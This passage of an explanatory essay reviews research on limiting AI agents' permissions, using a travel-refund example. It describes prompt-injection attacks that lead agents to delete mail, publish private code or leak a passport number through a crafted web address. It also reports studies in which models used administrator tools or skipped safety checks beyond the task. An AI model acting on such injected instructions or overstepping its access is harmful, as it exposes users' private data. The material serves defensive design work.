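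Asking the user can help because they may know things that no document contains. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. A known drawback is that people come to approve prompts out of habit.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected against agent overreach when they set rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a scripted agent through the same simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on automated review by a model. The remaining participants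 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. The 35 people in the rules group faced a total of 245 unrequested actions, and 148 went ahead. They had approved 133 of those when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

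Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so the rules settled little in advance. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the minutes spent on the rules. Judging from the figures, people who reviewed every action let through about 40% of the overreach. Participants' own money and messages weren't at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people who had set rules approved more.

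For the refund, an "ask" rule on private information would require the agent to ask the traveller about every statement, while an "allow" rule would let it open all of them.

### Deriving permissions from the task text

Software could instead read the request and work out what access the task needs. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it required, out of 15 such as reading email, reading a database and sending email outside the company.

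Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model given six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

| Method | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, standard setting | 23% | 21% |
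| RoBERTa-large, most permissive setting | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

A task can count in both columns if the model grants the wrong permission and withholds the right one. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The system had to grant too little on fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of what it granted, averaged across the permissions, had to be necessary. No setting met both conditions. At the strictest setting of RoBERTa-large, an average of 94.1% of what it granted was necessary, but it granted too little on 27% of tasks.

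The results look better when measured by risk. Limits for each department removed 27.9% of access, weighted by danger, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%, which supports choosing permissions by task instead of by job. However, the measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

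For the refund, a bigger problem is that these permissions cover kinds of access rather than particular items. Even a perfect prediction might include permission to read email, which would open all 8,000 messages. In Noyan's results, three broad permissions, for reading databases, email and the company's internal wiki, caused 58% of the unnecessary grants at the recommended setting. Noyan therefore suggests dividing such permissions more finely before trying to improve the model.

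The task description must also be trustworthy. If the traveller pastes in a message from someone posing as the airline, the attacker's words become part of that description. Noyan accepts that the model will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with its input.

### Predicting from earlier choices

Another approach is to predict what the user will allow from what they have allowed before. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. The researchers then built a system that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences.

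The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history from the user, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system predicted only the cases it was most confident about, but someone would still have to decide the others.

The system's precision was 92.8% and its recall was 85.2%. If a positive prediction means permission to share, the person wanted to withhold about 7% of the data the system released, and the system withheld about 15% of what the person was willing to share.

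Correctly predicting that a user would agree to share data doesn't show that the task needs it. A traveller who has often given airlines a passport number would probably do so again, even for a domestic flight refund that doesn't require it. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often shared too much or too little, so a system that learns from people's choices can learn their mistakes. Most people also claim travel refunds too rarely to build up much history for the system to learn from.

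Users may not be able to correct what such a system learns. Michael and Roesner found two other proposals that update permissions based on which actions a user allows or refuses. Neither gave the user a way to prevent or reverse the updates.

### Finding the smallest set for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the necessary access from the agent's plan. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits them all. The user can then refuse any new scopes or approve them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope checks each later call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

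Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest set, because several scopes may permit the same call. This is true of 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. The solver therefore considers all the calls together:

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), with at least one selected scope permitting each call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope allows. Suppose an email service offers three scopes, and the agent has to search for a message and download its attachment.

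| Scope | Operations allowed | Permits the search | Permits the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4 | Yes | No |
| Attachments | 4 others | No | Yes |
| Receipts | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The solver selects Receipts, which permits both the search and the download and allows only five operations. The narrowest scope for each call would be Messages for the search and Attachments for the download, which together allow eight.

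This works only if the plan includes both calls from the start. If the agent plans the search first and discovers the attachment later, the solver starts with Messages. It keeps existing grants when it calculates additions, so it then adds Attachments, which raises the total it minimizes by four, instead of Receipts, which would raise it by five. The agent ends up with all eight operations. The refund has the same problem, because nobody can write a complete plan until the agent has done much of the work.

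Counting operations is also a crude measure of risk, because deleting a mailbox counts the same as reading one message. In Xu's BigQuery comparison, this measure would favour the scope that allows changes to data over the read-only one. Zhu and colleagues say developers can use a different measure.

MiniScope was tested with invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the least access instead, proprietary models scored between 70% and 83% for optimality, and open-source models between 20% and 34%. MiniScope's solver is optimal by its own definition, so the useful finding is how far the models fell short. MiniScope slowed the agent by 1% to 7%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

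If a plan includes a harmful action, even the smallest set of permissions for that plan allows it. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete messages, which gives the user a chance to notice the extra request. But if the instruction had been to read another message, the agent's existing read access would have covered it, and no prompt would have appeared.

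### Leaving the choice to the agent

Within any limits, an agent still chooses which of its tools to use. Broad grants would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would work. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had one task and six tools that could each complete it, three standard and three more powerful. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database.

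The standard tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted it as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models that people can run themselves. It was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Models released since then may behave differently.

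For most models, the least common form of overreach was affecting more people or resources than necessary. They more often used administrator powers or bypassed a safety check. Qwen3.5-397B's rate of overreach was 13.1% in scenarios where the powerful tools had a wider reach and 45.7% where they skipped a check. A grant that limits which items an agent can reach, but not which operations it can perform, would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

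A possible remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of over-privileged choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Control labels about response times didn't significantly reduce the rate for any model.

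Most of that improvement was only a delay in using a powerful tool. The agent tried each standard tool once and then used a powerful one, although any standard tool would have worked on a second attempt. When Parkinson and colleagues combined the labels with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% with neither.

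Without labels or special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of them. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. If the travel website were briefly unavailable, an agent this cautious might abandon a valid refund claim, while a less cautious one might start looking through the traveller's whole card account. The first mistake is easier to correct because the traveller knows the claim is unfinished.

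### Can anyone know the limits in advance?

Noyan argues that companies give employees permissions by role because choosing them for every task was never practical. But an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, which makes exact limits possible. If the limits are set before work begins, instructions hidden in a document the agent reads later can't expand them. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades detection.

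Wu and colleagues disagree that anyone can list the necessary resources at the start, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it encounters. They also think agents need too much data for users to approve each item, so they want software to predict the users' answers. The objection is that a prediction replaces the user's choice. In user-driven access control, the user gives permission by picking an item. When a model predicts that the user would agree, the user has done nothing that could count as permission for this task.

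The refund example supports Wu and colleagues' view of what anyone can know beforehand. The request "sort out my travel refund" doesn't identify the card, the company responsible or the hotel receipt. Noyan's evidence comes from a different kind of work, in which a written policy describes what each department does. Even there, the trained model withheld something necessary in about a fifth of the tasks.

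Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants and compared them in three scenarios with three simulated users. No design was best in every case. They found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security and that help from AI could make decisions less demanding, but that designers have to allow for people getting tired of prompts. According to Yan, one assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which didn't always suit later cases. Simulated users can't show how well real people would decide, and Yan's participants approved many actions they hadn't asked for.

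The best method therefore depends on the task:

- Picking first suits tasks with a few known items, such as comparing two builders' quotes.
- Task text suits routine company work, such as sending a monthly report to an auditor, especially if administrators can correct missing permissions.
- Earlier choices suit facts that people share often, such as a name and date of birth for bookings. They are a poor guide to rare or sensitive requests.
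- A solver suits a plan with fixed steps, such as copying event dates from one calendar to another.
- Approving additions suits investigations such as the refund, provided that the agent asks for a few recognisable items and not for every small step.

### A picker for agents

An agent could use a picker much as an app does. If it needed the March card statement, it would ask the operating system or the bank to open a selection screen, and the traveller would tap the right document. The agent would receive only that statement. Google Drive's per-file scope already allows this for documents. The traveller would also see the actual item, which is easier to judge than a prompt for "access to financial data".

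The traveller may not know which email contains the hotel receipt, but the agent can help find it without access to the whole mailbox. The agent could suggest search terms, and the email service could show the matches only to the traveller, who would choose which to share. Apple's Contact Access Button divides the work in a similar way. The agent could then complete the claim with access to four messages instead of 8,000. It would learn nothing about the unselected messages, as long as the service didn't report the number of matches.

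The agent could save the traveller effort by ticking the items likely to be needed and leaving the traveller to confirm them. This would weaken the protection, because people may confirm without looking. Apple's safeguard, which withholds the data of photos ticked in advance, wouldn't work here because the agent doesn't have that data yet and needs it for the task. Requiring a separate tap on each item would be slower but safer.

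A picker can't verify that a request is honest, whether it comes from an app or an agent. A fake airline email could lead the agent to ask for a passport scan.

The traveller also has to be available to respond. An agent working overnight could collect its requests and present them together in the morning. That delay is usually acceptable for a refund, but not for rebooking a flight that leaves at dawn. In that case, the traveller would have to grant broader access beforehand or risk missing the flight.

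In some tasks, selecting the resources is the work the user wants done. For example, the traveller might ask the agent to find every refund that any company has owed them in the past five years. They could limit the agent to certain years or senders, but the agent or a separate search program would still have to read thousands of emails to find the few that matter.

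## What limiting resources does not prevent

The argument's fourth premise, that limiting the resources limits the harm, is only partly true. A narrow grant limits what an agent can read or change, but not what it does with the information afterwards. Suppose the traveller with the cancelled flight lets the agent read only the four messages that the refund claim needs. The agent could still send the booking confirmation, which includes the traveller's passport number, to a fraudster posing as the airline.

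Phone apps have the same gap. A photo picker can ensure that a messaging app receives one photo instead of 10,000, but the app can send that photo over the network, and the phone doesn't track where it goes. The developer could sell it or use it to train a face recognition system. Only the law and the app store's rules restrict this. Roesner and colleagues' 2012 design also did not address harmful content or malicious apps that users mistake for legitimate ones.

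An app follows code written in advance, so researchers can test what it sends and where, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, and a stranger may influence the choice. Pirch and colleagues found that all four open-source agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the text the language model works from. An instruction on a web page therefore reaches the model alongside the user's own. The agent may also hold grants for email, files and payments at once, and it can use all of them.

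Harm can also occur without an attacker. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that language models misinterpret requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when everything they read is trustworthy.

### Disclosure

Permission to read a document is not permission to send it to someone. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could process them on the user's own systems or upload them to an outside analysis service. Both plans read the same records, so a grant that only lists the records allows either, even though the second gives them to another company.

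A general rule about who may receive data is hard to write because people want different things. Michael and Roesner consider a product that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

An agent whose email tool is blocked can still leak data by opening a web page. It can add the passport number to the page's address, and whoever runs the site will receive it. For a travel assistant with access to private data, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed itself.

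### Combination

Some grants that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. An agent can't leak a contract if it can't read it or can't contact anyone. But if an agent can read the contract, browse the web and send email, instructions on a web page could lead it to email the contract to a stranger. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

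A narrow grant can break up the dangerous combination. With a token for only the public repository, the agent in the GitHub attack described earlier would have had no private code to publish. Narrow tokens help less when the task requires that combination. An agent that answers public bug reports by checking a private repository needs access to both, and a hidden instruction could make it publish the private code.

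Noyan proposes banning certain combinations of permissions. In the fictional company used for the permission experiments, an agent that can read the database can't also send external email or make web requests. If a task appears to need both, the system removes external communication. This closes the most obvious route for a leak, but it also stops an agent from emailing sales figures to an outside auditor. Bitfrost's rule against combining file access with network access likewise prevented online backups.

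### Effects

Sometimes a single permitted action causes all the damage. Suppose an agent has permission to make one payment of €2,000 for a supplier's invoice. If a forged email has changed the account number, the agent can lose the full €2,000 without exceeding its grant. Fixing the recipient's account in advance would prevent this if the user knows the right number. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

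Limits on the number of actions can also fail. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent allowed to buy one item passes the job to two other agents, each also allowed to buy one. Both buy the item, so the user ends up with two even though neither agent exceeded its limit. A single agent can also order twice if the shop's reply is delayed and the agent tries again.

To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one reserves the purchase before making it. A repeated order also needs the same reference number as the original, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. But an agent that gets no reply may change its plan and try a different shop, which has no record of the first order.

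Revoking access can stop an agent from reading more files, but it can't undo many of the things the agent has already done, such as sending an email or placing an order that a shop has accepted.

### The Rule of Two

Meta addresses combinations with a simple rule for designing agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

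- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message designed to make it act against its user.

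| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's messages |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Any help with the real mailbox |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unsupervised messages to new people |

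The last design is the most useful of the three for an ordinary mailbox. It would also suit the refund agent, which reads companies' emails, opens card statements and submits a claim. The traveller would check the claim before the agent submitted it.

An agent can also change from one pair of properties to another. For instance, it could search the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. A hidden instruction from the web might still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files to anyone.

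Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as leaks, but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it had no private data, even if it read untrusted input and could change things. Willison pointed out that such an agent can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so this kind of agent could act only in an isolated environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly identifying every system that matters.

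Meta says the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it, and isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted files and can edit them satisfies the rule, but it could still delete the wrong file.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues build the Rule of Two into a proposed permission system called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can get more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. A separate program, the issuer, grants and withdraws the extra access. It also enforces a ceiling, a list of permission combinations that the agent may never hold.

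Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time. In the paper's example, each minute of access has a basic price of one unit for reading, three for writing and nine for administrator powers. The issuer multiplies the price by:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already holds. If the session holds one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. If it holds two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. A third would make φ 1 and the multiplier infinite, so the issuer refuses the request regardless of the remaining budget.

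Suppose a coding agent has to fix a public project after reading bug reports from strangers. The reports count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a second property, and reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that requested both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. One that read the code first, then had write access for only six minutes, would use 93, including a few units added for repeated requests.

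The properties stay with the session after access ends, because the agent's context still contains what it read. In a simulated attack, the agent reads a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. It borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it from borrowing more. The issuer refuses its attempts to publish, even after the agent has lost access to those repositories.

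The ceiling therefore prevents the leak in this example, while the budget only limits how many private repositories the agent can read and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget "limits exposure rather than harm", since a leak can take seconds. They recommend that anything irreversible either be subject to the ceiling or need approval each time.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal without an experiment. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and say nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to the prices. The earlier test of tool labels gives some reason to doubt that they would, because much of the improvement was only a delay before the agent used a powerful tool. The ceiling works even if the agent ignores prices, but it requires correct labels and an issuer the agent cannot bypass.

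The ceiling can also block legitimate work. A programmer may want an agent to move private code into a public repository, but a session that has read both the private code and untrusted text can't publish anything. The owner would have to approve an exception or use a trusted process to clean the code before another session published it.

### Following data after access

The Rule of Two treats everything in a session alike. Information-flow control instead gives each piece of data its own labels and applies them to anything the agent derives from it. FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, uses one label to record whether the data is trusted and another to record who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if it draws on any untrusted text.

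Ordinary code checks these labels before the agent does anything consequential. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two main rules:

- The agent may act if it made the decision using only trusted information.
- It may also send data if every recipient has permission to read that data, even if untrusted text influenced the decision.

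A user might ask an agent to summarise the emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, when one of those emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to an attacker. If the agent reads that email directly, its context becomes untrusted, and the first rule then stops it from sending anything. The second rule also blocks the forwarding, because the attacker doesn't have permission to read the private message. It allows the summary to go to the manager only if the manager has permission to read every email the summary draws on.

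This addresses disclosure directly and prevents many dangerous combinations without banning them from the whole session. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents. It offers less protection against harmful effects, because an agent can still misunderstand a trusted instruction and pay the wrong bill.

### The cost in completed tasks

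Labels tend to accumulate as an agent works. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that everything sensitive data contributes to becomes sensitive too, a problem called label creep. Similarly, an agent that reads a stranger's email in the morning may be unable to pay a bill that afternoon without approval.

*SPA* (2026) reports that, in tests on AgentDojo, information-flow control eliminated the last four successful attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Plans often failed the checks because they used text from an untrusted source as an input to a more sensitive tool. Many ordinary tasks, such as paying the amount shown on an emailed invoice, require this.

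Keeping untrusted text away from the main agent can reduce the loss. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports written by strangers. The agent gives each report to a second model that can't access files or the network. The second model answers a single question about the report, and a program reduces the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious report can change the answer but can't pass instructions to the main agent.

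Even a one-word answer can do harm if the question matters enough. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. A false "yes" could lead to the release of confidential data, so the system also has to check that the source has authority to answer.

An agent can also ask the user to approve the data instead of each action. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing ten tasks. If the user confirms that the email is trustworthy, the agent can carry out all ten tasks after one approval instead of ten. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans, and it reduced the need for human intervention by up to 1.9 times compared with FIDES. However, a user who approves the email without reading it carefully also approves any malicious instruction inside.

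Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, tested a system that suggests ways to continue when a check fails, such as requesting approval for one specific action or having a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted text. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 trials. On a set of business tasks, one model completed 88% with the full system and 35% without the suggestions.

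APPA also checks what a tool is about to read. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based only on what the agent has already read would allow this, because the agent hasn't seen the ledger yet. APPA includes the ledger's restrictions in its check before the call starts, which it can do only if the tool's description correctly states what the tool reads.

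These results are encouraging, but Kravchenko and colleagues repeated only 44 task designs, and they note that finding no successful attacks doesn't prove that attacks are impossible. Their results can't be compared directly with those from *SPA* because *SPA* used different tasks.

Researchers are also trying to remove unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method that keeps only the labels of inputs that influence a tool call. It removed more label creep than any of the seven alternatives tested, although its lead over one of them was not significant. It kept the labels on almost all the inputs behind attacks, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping every label because a missing label could let an attack through.

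Better system design can reduce label creep but not eliminate it. Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of tasks shared among several agents. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when only certain agents handled sensitive tools. But even the best design tested lost some usefulness to label creep. They conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels, which means someone must decide when data is safe to release.

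### What a smaller reach still achieves

Narrow grants limit the damage that can come from what an agent reads, however the agent behaves. An attacker who takes over an agent with access to 8,000 emails could leak all of them, while one who takes over the refund agent could leak only the four that the traveller picked. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack or labelling the emails correctly. In the *L3M* example, the second model has so little access that an attacker gains almost nothing by controlling it.

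The harm doesn't fall as fast as the number of items shared, because the items a task needs are often among the most sensitive. Suppose 40 of the traveller's 8,000 emails contain financial or identity details, including three of the four picked for the refund. The narrow grant exposes 2,000 times fewer emails, but only about 13 times fewer sensitive ones. Small grants also add up. An agent that receives four new emails a week and remembers them all will have about 200 after a year.

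A narrow grant limits how many files an agent can damage, and the user may be able to restore them from a backup. It limits the harm from payments and messages much less, because that harm depends more on the amount, the recipient and the content than on the number of resources. The fourth premise therefore holds well for reading and editing, but poorly for sending messages and making payments.

Narrow grants can still make those actions safer by making them easier to check. If the refund agent has seen only four emails, the traveller can look through the claim and its attachments in a minute or so before approving it. If the agent has read the whole mailbox, the claim could contain private information from any of the 8,000 emails, which would be harder for the traveller to spot.
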